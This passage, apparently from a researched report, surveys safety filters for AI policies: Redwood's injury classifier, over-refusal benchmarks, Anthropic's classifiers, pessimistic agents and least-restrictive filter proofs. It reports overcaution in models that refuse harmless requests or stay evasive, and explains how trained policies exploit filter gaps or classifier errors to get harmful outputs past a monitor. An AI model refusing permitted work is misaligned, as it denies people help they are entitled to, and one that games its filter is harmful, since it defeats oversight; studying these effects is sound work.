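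Another follow-up result raises doubts about what the classifier had learned. When the team applied a threshold of 50% instead of the conservative one to the contractors' software-assisted rewrites, most of which were injurious, the classifier labeled more than 99% of them safe. Yet in the paper's own checks, at the conservative threshold, it missed very few injuries among rewrites of this kind. Training had apparently raised the injurious rewrites' scores from almost nothing to slightly above 0.18%, which was enough for them to be rejected at the conservative threshold.

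The classifier may also have learned to detect telltale signs of the contractors' edits, which Redwood Research suspected explained much of the measured gain. If so, that part of the gain would not help it catch an injury described in ordinary prose. More frequent retraining might have helped, because contractors would have had to write failures without those signs.

The team concluded only that developers should not expect to make a classifier robust in a hard setting if they make many mistakes. It did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples and better choices might have produced a better classifier.

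### The abandoned second step

Filtering by repeated sampling took a lot of compute. Because the classifier rejected 50–60% of proposals, the generator had to write 2 to 2.5 sentences on average for each one kept, and the classifier had to evaluate them all. The planned second step was to avoid this by training a single generator with the classifier as its reward model.

Redwood Research expected this step to be much easier to evaluate than the first, because checking an output with a classifier takes far less work than asking a person. But any injury the classifier missed would then have counted as a success.

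Redwood Research dropped the second step in 2022. Making a generator reliable enough to run without a filter would have required new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Redwood judged that the main benefit would be a lower running cost. Its cheaper alternative was the combined network described earlier, in which a built-in classifier filters a generator that ordinary training has made 99.9% reliable, so only about one output in a thousand would need redrawing. Google's dialogue model LaMDA already combined generation and filtering in this way. Redwood never built its own version, and expected that doing both in one model would reduce performance somewhat further.

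Whether the second step would have increased injuries depends on the reward. With the pass-or-fail reward considered earlier, training multiplies the odds of passing by exp(β) without changing the proportions among accepted continuations. Raising the pass rate on a prompt to 99.9% takes β = 5.8 if 75% of continuations passed before training, and β = 9.1 if only 10% did. The trained generator would then produce in a single draw much the same text as repeated sampling does, with the same share of false accepts.

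A graded reward, such as the estimated probability that a continuation is safe, would behave differently. All accepted continuations would earn between 0.998 and 1, too narrow a range to favour false accepts by much. But a continuation with a 1% estimated chance of injury would still earn 0.99, so the reward would do little to keep the generator below a threshold of 0.18%. To strengthen that incentive, a developer might reward the log-odds of safety instead. Lowering the score from 0.18% to 0.01% would then earn 2.9 more reward. At β = 2, this would raise the probability of an injurious continuation scored at 0.01% by a factor of about 325 relative to a harmless one scored at 0.18%. Harmless continuations with equally low scores would gain just as much, so the share of injuries would rise only if they were unusually common among the continuations with the lowest scores.

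With a pass-or-fail reward, Redwood was probably right that the second step was mainly a matter of cost. But the formula describes ideal training, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments passed harm rose only under the pass-or-fail reward. The formula also leaves out any reward for good writing, which could favour some injuries.

Ziegler and colleagues came closest to training a policy against their classifier when they briefly tried to produce more adversarial examples. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text contained an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for texts on which the two disagreed. Often the classifier that was wrong had rejected a harmless text, which was not the kind of mistake they wanted. The model's outputs also became repetitive. The researchers did not pursue the idea or collect careful data on it, so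 the attempt provides little evidence about how easily a policy could learn to get injuries past a classifier. They had expected difficulties anyway because they thought a policy should not have more information than the classifier, an argument that Ziegler later called "a little bit overstated".

In its reassessment, Redwood Research wished it had made a fine-tuned generator the final product. Its classifier could miss an injury because it had not understood the sentence, and using a larger model would fix many such failures but teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood would have preferred to count only vividly described injuries as failures and to train the generator to avoid writing them. A generator too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and one that did fail would have to have learned how such descriptions work. Redwood hoped it could also learn to avoid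 them.

### People searching in place of the policy

The contractors' search for failures is the project's best evidence about a policy that has a reason to get past the filter. The team had considered accepting only failures that the generator might plausibly write. Ziegler explained on AXRP that this would have protected the classifier against the wrong thing, because a generator that had begun working against its filter would no longer write what it used to. The time a person needs to find a failure therefore indicates how hard it would be for such a generator to "sneak something by this filter".

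By that measure, a filter that passed about three injuries in 100,000 ordinary outputs was still fairly easy to beat. Contractors needed 26 minutes per failure against the best version, and a skilled researcher needed 40 minutes to produce a blatant failure. A policy trained under an accept-or-reject filter could make millions of proposals, but unlike the contractors, it would not see the classifier's exact score. It would also need to be rewarded for moving towards sentences that the generator hardly ever produces, such as the one about the exploding eyes.

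The project's other main finding, that strict filtering barely reduced quality, may depend on the task. Ziegler said on AXRP that a story can go in many directions, which made it easier to find a good continuation that the filter would accept. He guessed that on a task that requires steering towards a particular result, a developer could not be as conservative without a significant loss of quality. He also conceded that the generator's tendency to write about Alex Rider might have lowered the standard the filtered text had to meet.

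People judged the continuations one sentence at a time. Ziegler expected a whole story written by filtering each sentence in turn to become rather boring, since every scene would have to continue without anyone getting hurt. The risk of an injury would also accumulate with each sentence, although he thought later injuries would be less likely if the story had been peaceful so far.

The branch-cleaning agent has much less freedom than a storyteller to avoid what the filter blocks. A storyteller can steer the plot away from a fight without making the story worse, but if the filter blocks every deletion the user asked for, the agent can't complete the task with any other command.

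## How a conservative filter leaves the policy with little to do

If the filter blocks every deletion, the branch-cleaning agent has to choose among whatever is left, such as listing the branches or asking the user which ones to delete. Leaving false accepts aside for the moment, the most that a policy can earn under a filter with threshold τ is

*V*(τ) = max *r(a)*,

where the maximum runs over the safe actions in the accepted set. The fallback action is always available, so *V* never drops below its reward. Because lowering τ only removes actions, *V* then either falls or stays the same. A filter that blocks nine-tenths of the safe actions leaves *V* unchanged if the best one survives, while a filter that blocks a single safe action can be very costly if nothing else does the job.

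The table gives invented figures for a repository full of old branches. The reward for a deletion is the share of the old branches it removes. Asking the user earns a small reward because the user sometimes deletes a few branches in reply.

| Action | Estimated probability of harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user which branches to delete | Fallback, always accepted | 0.15 |
| Delete merged local branches that the agent created itself | 0.003 | 0.10 |
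| Delete all merged local branches | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Back up the unmerged local branches, then delete every local branch | 0.08 | 0.80 |

*V* falls from 0.80 at τ = 0.1 to 0.60 at τ = 0.05 and 0.15 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01 the filter still accepts one kind of deletion, but asking gets more reward, so a policy trained for reward should learn to ask.

Suppose β, the optimization pressure, is 25, and the untrained agent makes the best deletion the filter accepts 20% of the time and otherwise ends up asking. With the threshold τ at 0.01, asking earns 0.05 more than the deletion, so training multiplies the odds of asking by exp(25 × 0.05), or 3.5, and the agent ends up asking 93% of the time. With τ at 0.05, the deletion earns 0.45 more than asking, so training multiplies its odds by about 77,000 and the agent almost never asks. Training works equally well in both cases, but at the lower threshold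 asking is the best safe action. The agent also has more to gain from an exploit at that threshold, because a server deletion that the filter misses earns 0.85 more than the best safe action, compared with 0.40 more at the higher threshold.

If the filter replaces blocked commands with questions, proposing a blocked deletion earns the same reward as asking outright, so training gives the agent no reason to stop proposing them. The user can't tell whether the agent has learned to ask or the filter keeps replacing its commands with questions.

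Human judges can have the same effect as a strict filter. Anthropic found in 2022 that crowdworkers had rewarded an assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant learned to refuse many controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. When Qwen3Guard's developers rewarded a policy only for safety, it learned to refuse almost everything. Ball and Haupt saw a similar collapse when they removed part of their method.

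### Blocked actions, slow learning and repeated sampling

A filtered policy can do worse than an unfiltered one for several reasons, and more training or more computation cures only some of them.

If the filter blocks the best safe action, training cannot raise the policy's performance above *V*. Only a better filter or a new safe way of doing the job will help.

A strict filter also slows learning, because blocked proposals all earn the same reward. With Lee and colleagues' algorithm, for example, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all eight answers to it earn the same reward. If the filter blocks a share *b* of proposals independently, it blocks all eight with probability *b*⁸. That is 0.4% when the filter blocks half of the proposals, 43% when it blocks nine in ten, and 92% when it blocks 99 in 100. When the filter blocks 99 in 100, the policy needs about thirteen times as many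 prompts for each useful update as when it blocks half. The problem eases once the policy has learned to propose things that pass, so a developer who measures how much a filter hinders the policy early in training may overestimate the effect.

Blocking an action also prevents the filter from getting evidence about it. If the filter never lets the agent back up unmerged branches and delete them, nobody finds out whether that is safe, and the estimate stays at 0.08.

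Repeated sampling takes computation and time, but training under the filter can avoid most of this by teaching the policy to propose something acceptable straight away. Sampling for longer doesn't help if the filter rejects every useful proposal.

A developer can diagnose the loss in performance by giving the policy more training and more attempts. Any gap that remains is probably due to blocked actions.

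### Where the valuable actions are

A conservative filter blocks little useful work if the most valuable actions are familiar. People have approved thousands of deletions of merged local branches, so even a strict filter can classify one as safe. The filter blocks much more if the value lies in doing something new. If it accepts only what resembles approved examples, it will block most of the useful work of an agent that looks for a better algorithm. It also blocks a lot if useful actions closely resemble harmful ones. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may ask many of the same questions.

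An average over all prompts can hide these differences. Shlegeris pointed out that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were likely to continue with an injury, so a quality test on such excerpts mostly shows whether the filtered model matches the unfiltered one where that should be extremely easy. Suppose a filter leaves 99% of prompts untouched and ruins the continuations of the remaining 1%, so that readers always prefer the unfiltered text there. The filtered text would still win 49.5% of comparisons overall, above the 48% that Redwood Research required. Shlegeris considered testing instead on excerpts that the original author had continued with an injury, which would show how well the filter handles a fight scene.

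A developer can sometimes keep a filter from blocking as much useful work by drawing the boundary where useful and harmful work differ. *Claude Opus 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Anthropic's filters for that model let anyone look for security flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs. Programmers look for bugs in source code as part of ordinary development, whereas attackers more often have only the compiled version. The rule still blocks some people who have a compiled program and just want to know whether it is safe. Anthropic said these filters would trigger 85% less often than before.

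The right boundary also depends on what the policy can do. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of its cyber capabilities, so its filters are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, though they produce fewer false rejects than Fable 5's did at launch. The filters may therefore allow a request on one model and block the same request on another.

### Over-refusal in recent models

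Researchers usually measure lost usefulness by counting refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusals. A model that never refuses anything has the lowest refusal rate, so a low rate is not necessarily good. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives 19 models 141 biology research prompts, and according to its title, the refusal rate alone misranks them. As a control, the benchmark includes another 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse. Each model receives each of these five times and should refuse at least 95% of the time, so it can fail to refuse at most three times out of 75. Blocks by the provider's filters count as refusals, so the benchmark measures policy and filter together, as a user experiences them.

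*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* measures both kinds of error on Qwen3 models. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a tool for looking up 107 safety rules, then trained it by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with extra reward for complying with requests that only sounded sensitive. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each version refused, with the average safety score in the last row.

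| Test set | Original model | With rules to consult | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 19.8% | 79.2% | 6.0% |
| OKTest | 5.3% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| XSTest | 3.2% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| WildGuardTest, harmless part | 1.9% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | 0.0% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| **Average over-refusal** | 6.0% | 23.4% | 6.0% |
| **Average safety score** | 65.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |

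Consulting the rules made the model much safer but much less useful, though the loss of usefulness varied widely between test sets. The model refused four out of five prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and between 7% and 14% in the other four sets. When the prompt included safety rules or their headings by default, models tended to match a request to some prohibited category even where none applied. The larger Qwen3-14B did no better with the same tool, refusing 28.4% of harmless prompts on average.

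Training brought the average refusal rate back to the original model's 6.0%, but most of the recovery came from OR-Bench-Hard, and the harmless prompts used in training came from the same benchmark family. On the other four sets, the trained model refuses 6.0% of prompts on average, compared with 2.6% for the original. Its safety score is also less certain, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and judged the results, so any answer that exploited its errors would still count as safe. On every row of the table, the trained model still does far better than the untrained model with rules.

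Over-refusal sometimes rises from one model to the next. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in sensitive areas, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, Sonnet 5, released in 2026, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. But Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model, and Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests. Anthropic was testing its own models, and its prompts may be easier than those specialists send.

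### The cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first filter of this kind was too cautious to deploy. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Its developers had prioritized robustness when they designed it and set its thresholds. An improved version with the same broad purpose, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic and resisted a sample of earlier attacks better.

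False rejects fell 25-fold without any loss of robustness on that sample, so most of the 44% came from poor classification. The developers had used more data, reset the thresholds, and expanded the written list of harmless topics from which they generated training examples. A filter that can recognize ordinary chemistry can be stricter about everything else, and in a separate test, adding the harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

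A narrower version, covering only chemical weapons, added the 0.38 percentage points of refusals and 23.7% of computation mentioned earlier. The refusal figure represents about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. Of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times their average for all traffic.

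In 2026 the company published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four designs. The first row below shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The last column shows how many serious failures paid testers found per million attempts.

| Design | Refusals on production traffic | Computation, first design = 100 | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
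| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on numbers the model produces internally as it writes, so it takes almost no extra compute. It monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. Only 0.05% of all traffic ends in a refusal, so the system releases about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flags. The probe can be very cautious because flagging an exchange only sends it to the classifier, which inconveniences the user far less than a refusal.

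The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must come from something other than the new design, perhaps the different thresholds or conversations. The four designs' failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures, too few to rank the last three. The fall in computation is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the newest adds less than 1%.

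An average refusal rate can also hide how often these classifiers block harmless scientific requests. Anthropic set a probe and two ordinary classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe was nearly as robust as the better classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

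A cautious agent can still act if someone can show it what to do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent of this kind and prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. The agent is cautious in its own planning and has no separate filter.

The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction κ (which Cohen and Hutter call β). It then calculates each plan's expected reward under each selected model and picks the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. A larger κ brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues later used a similar set of plausible theories in their filter to estimate harm.

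Such an agent would rarely try anything new, because some model on the list usually predicts that a new action will go badly. It can therefore hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case figure is zero, which means that every plan looks potentially disastrous.

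The branch-cleaning agent's mentor might be an experienced programmer. At first the agent hands over nearly every decision. Each time the programmer backs up and deletes unmerged branches without trouble, the agent assigns less probability to the models that predicted trouble and becomes more willing to do the same. A filter that only refuses such deletions never collects this evidence.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, as time goes on, the agent's expected reward comes to at least match the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a limit on new kinds of accident. Let *E* be an event that has never happened, such as the loss of a colleague's work, and let *w* be the probability that the agent initially gives to a world exactly like the real one except that all reward stops once *E* occurs. Then the probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause *E*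 is at most

(1 − κ)/*w*.

The proof relies on the two worlds being indistinguishable until *E* occurs. The evidence cannot lower the probability of the alternative world relative to the real one, so a large enough κ will probably keep it among the models the agent considers. In that world, any plan that immediately causes *E* has a value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or know about it in advance, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to represent it.

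The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid being the first to lose a colleague's work, but also the first to use a convenient new command. A strong guarantee also requires extreme pessimism. If *w* is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires κ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world-model and so relax this requirement.

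A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could act on any pattern it was more than 99% sure of, and that people overlook many such patterns. Far fewer patterns would meet the level of certainty in the previous example.

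The results are asymptotic, so they don't establish how long the agent will depend on its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for an agent with a rich set of models. In general, the losses along the way can't be bounded, since some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the very worst outcome was more harmful than helpful. The theory does show that caution need not leave an agent useless forever, provided its fallback is a competent person who acts in its place. Someone who has to choose an action may also pay more attention than someone who only approves permission prompts, though the theory doesn't cover mentor fatigue.

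### Whether developers will keep a costly filter

Hubinger's test of competitiveness suggests that a developer will eventually loosen a filter that makes its model less competitive. The history of Anthropic's classifiers partly supports this. The 2025 paper concluded that its system was viable to deploy, but a year later *Constitutional Classifiers++* stated that the same system's refusals and computing costs had "limited the deployment viability", even though the refusals affected only 0.38% of traffic.

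Commercial limits can also affect a developer's initial choice of threshold. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers decided how many false rejects they would tolerate, including at most an extra 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations and at most an extra 5% on a set of harmless prompts that sound sensitive. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but it means that the limits on false rejects determine how much safety the filter provides. The rule discussed earlier, τ = *R*/(*A* + *R*), instead derives the tolerable number of false rejects from how bad each kind of error is.

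That rule can justify a very costly filter where a false accept could be catastrophic. Suppose an agent does work worth $1 million a day and a filter halves this. If the filter also removes a daily risk of one in a thousand of an accident that would cost $1 billion, it prevents an expected loss of $1 million a day at a cost of $500,000, so it is worth having. But if the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the filter saves the developer just $100,000 a day, and switching it off is more profitable. If the developer keeps the filter anyway and most customers move to a competitor without one, most of the risk moves with them. The case for an expensive filter is therefore much stronger as a requirement for every developer than as a choice by one company acting alone.

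The number of users a filter affects also matters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its block on biology, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model, according to an early, unverified company figure cited by the website Tech Jack Solutions. A biologist could lose most of the new model's benefit while the average customer noticed nothing, and the block stayed in place for two months. Permission prompts in Claude Code, by contrast, interrupted everyone, and users often switched them off.

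## When a filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a safety filter that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one need not interfere with learning, and that a policy trained under it can do as well as the best safe policy. Many researchers have assumed that a filter always lowers performance, both by interfering with learning and by limiting what the policy can eventually achieve. Under an ideal filter, performance falls only as much as safety itself requires. That reduction can still be large, since a delivery robot that was free to run people over might deliver more parcels than any safe one.

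### The least-restrictive filter

Oh and colleagues start from a failure set, which contains the states that must never occur, such as a car touching a wall. Checking only one step ahead can miss a failure that is already unavoidable. For example, a car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. They therefore define the safe set, Ω, as the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the system for ever, however chance events turn out. From a state outside Ω, no fixed policy can guarantee that the system avoids failure.

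An action is safe in state *s* if every state it could lead to is in Ω. Write Safe(*s*) for the set of these actions. A filter φ, which turns a proposal *a* into a permitted action φ(*s*, *a*), is least-restrictive if, for every state in Ω and every proposal,

φ(*s*, *a*) is in Safe(*s*), and

φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already in Safe(*s*).

Such a filter has no false accepts and no false rejects. An action counts as unsafe even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving Ω. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning more often limit a policy's expected harm, but a policy can stay within that limit and still cause a rare disaster.

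The theorem concerns the filtered Markov decision process introduced earlier, and it has three parts.

- Whatever the policy proposes during training, the system never leaves Ω.
- Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded, discounted rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

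The safety claim follows from the definitions, since training starts in Ω and the filter lets through only actions that keep the system there. The convergence guarantee holds because the filter can be treated as part of the environment. The filtered process is then an ordinary decision process with slightly different rules, so every step of an existing convergence proof still applies.

For the optimality claim, let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected return from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step. In the filtered process, *V* satisfies

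*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] },

where *s*′ is the state that follows φ(*s*, *a*). For a policy that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* in Safe(*s*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }.

As *a* ranges over all possible proposals, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima are equal. Each equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the best return is the same in both problems. Which safe action the filter substitutes for a blocked one doesn't affect this optimum, because the policy can always propose the best safe action itself.

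The proof assumes that a least-restrictive filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Convergence also requires that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold under the filter. The developer must run the finished policy with the same filter, since a policy whose unsafe proposals were always corrected may still make them.

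Even with a perfect filter, learning may be slow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the steering limit is 10 degrees left. Proposals of 12 and 40 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from the reward that 12 was closer. They call this action aliasing. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the developer treats the filter as part of the environment or builds it into the policy. But in their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, unless they added a correction to the training.

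### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheel-drive car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The exact method for computing Ω is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and these tasks have 40 or more sensor readings, so the researchers trained a fallback policy to avoid failure. They also trained an estimate of how close the car would come to failure from a given state if it drove as safely as possible.

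They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter accepts a proposal if the learned estimate scores it above a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts it only if the simulated car safely comes almost to a stop. Nothing else in these tasks moves, so a stopped car stays safe, and a 100-step simulation can show that the car could remain safe forever.

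Each method had five runs per task. With the rollout-based filter, the car never hit or crossed anything in any run. With the value-based filter it sometimes did, but less often than with either of two methods that had no filter. One was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which allows the policy a limited number of violations. The other was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with each episode ending at the first violation.

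Filtering did not reduce the final return. On Goal, both filtered policies matched SAC, while CPO caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy under the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return, higher even than CPO eventually reached. The theorem does not predict such a gain. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped because fast driving near the wall often leads to collisions, and the filter kept the policy from wasting training on them.

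Neither filter was exactly least-restrictive. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe proposal if its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps, so the experiments also show that a little over-caution need not reduce performance. The violation counts cover the task policy's training but exclude the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of return and safety.

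The value-based filter had false accepts, but the policy did not learn to seek them out, probably because doing so did not increase its reward. A collision ended the episode and prevented any further reward, so training on the task reward was enough to teach the policy to avoid most of the filter's mistakes.

### When the filter makes mistakes

The proof also applies to an imperfect filter if Safe(*s*) is replaced by the set of actions the filter accepts. The best policy in the filtered process is then the best one that uses only accepted actions. If every accepted action is safe and the filter always has one to substitute, the system stays safe. It loses no performance if at least one of the best safe policies uses only accepted actions. Markgraf and colleagues note that engineers usually approximate the safe actions by a simple convex region inside the true set, so many working filters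 reject some safe actions.

If the accepted set contains an unsafe action, safety is no longer guaranteed, though convergence still is. The filtered process is still an ordinary decision process, and a good algorithm still converges on its best policy, which may now be unsafe. If it is, shrinking ε brings the learned policy closer to the exploit, whereas under a perfect filter it would bring the policy closer to the best safe policy. A weaker learner might never find the gap in the filter and so appear safe.

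Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, so standing still earns 0. It must never enter the loading bay or a narrow walkway between the shelves, because people work in both. It has four possible routes:

- a safe 4-step route along the edge of the bay, with a return of 6
- a safe 6-step route further from the bay, with a return of 4
- a safe 10-step detour, with a return of 0
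- an unsafe 2-step shortcut through the walkway, with a return of 8.

The reward does not account for the danger to people in the walkway. A filter has a gap if its map shows the bay but not the walkway, because it then classifies the shortcut as open floor. If the developer widens the filter's safety margin around the bay, the filter blocks the 4-step route and then the 6-step route, but it still does not block the walkway.

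The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for moderate optimization pressure, with β = 1. It assumes that the untrained robot takes an accepted shortcut on one trip in 1,000 and otherwise takes the best safe route that the filter allows. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Filter | Accepted routes | Best route under the filter | Trips by shortcut after moderate training |
|---|---|---|---|
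| Least-restrictive | 4, 6 and 10 steps | 4 steps, return 6 | None |
| Wide margin | 6 and 10 steps | 6 steps, return 4 | None |
| Very wide margin | 10 steps | 10 steps or standing still, return 0 | None |
| Gap, no extra margin | 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps | Shortcut, return 8 | 0.7% |
| Gap, wide margin | 2, 6 and 10 steps | Shortcut, return 8 | 5% |
| Gap, very wide margin | 2 and 10 steps | Shortcut, return 8 | 75% |

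Without the gap, extra caution makes the robot slower and eventually useless, but never dangerous. With the gap, a fully trained robot takes the shortcut at every margin, and a partly trained one takes it more often as the margin widens. The shortcut earns 2 more than the best safe route under the narrowest margin and 8 more under the widest. A developer who monitored only the bay would see the robot staying farther from it and might conclude that the wider margin was working.

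A filter would close the gap if it accepted only floor that somebody had surveyed and found clear. The robot would learn the 4-step route as long as the survey covered the edge of the bay.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results that follow the same pattern. In the simplest test, a point that can accelerate or brake along a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. The reward is highest at a distance of 2, so a policy can get more reward by breaking the rule. The table shows the rewards policies received after training under different filters, next to the reward of the best safe controller, which the researchers could calculate exactly. A barrier filter limits the point's speed towards the edge to a multiple of the remaining distance, without allowing for how hard the point can brake.

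| Controller | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy under FAITH's learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Policy under a barrier filter with multiple 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy under a barrier filter with multiple 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| Policy under FAITH's filter, trained with a quarter of the weight on safety | −208.2 | 0.01% |

The barrier filter with a multiple of 0.5 makes the point slow down long before it needs to, which lowers its return. With a multiple of 3, the point can approach the edge too fast to stop. The policy trained under that filter earned a higher return than any safe controller could, and broke the rule in every episode. The policy trained under the weakened version of FAITH's filter broke the rule in almost every episode.

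Zhang and colleagues also weakened the filter in the same way on a version of the Circle task. About 5% of episodes then contained a violation, but the return was 19.0, compared with 19.2 under the full filter. The weakened filter had false accepts in both tasks, but they raised the return only where the reward lay outside the permitted region.

Oh and colleagues point out that a least-restrictive filter works for any task in the same environment, so a developer needs to build it only once. A filter with a gap is less safe to reuse for new tasks. The warehouse filter might cause no harm for years with robots whose routes never pass the walkway, and then fail as soon as a developer trains a robot to deliver to the far side.

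### Learned filters in harder settings

FAITH extends filtered training to a humanoid robot with 29 joints and to situations in which no safe action exists. A neural network called the critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. The filter is a second network, which learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate below the limit. If a hard push has left the robot with no safe action, the same training makes the filter choose something close to the least harmful action. The task policy trains through this filter for task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version of FAITH and state that the theorem guarantees nothing about the learned filter.

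In simulation, the humanoid had to walk as directed without entering regions that represented people. An unfiltered policy stayed out of these regions in 80% of 4,096 episodes. FAITH's policy did so in 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A barrier filter at its most cautious setting was equally safe but kept only 86%. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each episode, FAITH's policy learned to deliberately fall away from the protected region. Its safety rate was the highest at 85.5%, but the best barrier filter reached 84.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. FAITH's return was also about 30% lower, since a fallen robot gets little reward for walking.

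In competitive games, an opponent's behaviour can make a safe action unsafe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. It proves that if both players have perfect filters and neither could gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The proof does not cover opponents who are willing to play unsafely.

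The S2C method first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the playing policy with that filter in place. The test was a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. S2C won 76.5% of its games against a pool of policies from other methods, and the next best method won 56.0%. The opponent that did best against S2C had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against each of the other methods, the best opponent's margin was at least 54 points.

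Wu and colleagues also added the finished filter to policies that had trained without one. In this game, the share of games without a safety violation rose for all four methods, by as much as 22 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7 points and stayed far below S2C's. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, three of the four methods won less often with the filter than without it. The policies kept proposing actions that the filter overrode. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their Circle task, where the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when they did not train the policy through the filter. Training under a filter exposes its false accepts to optimization, but adding the filter only after training can make the policy much less useful.

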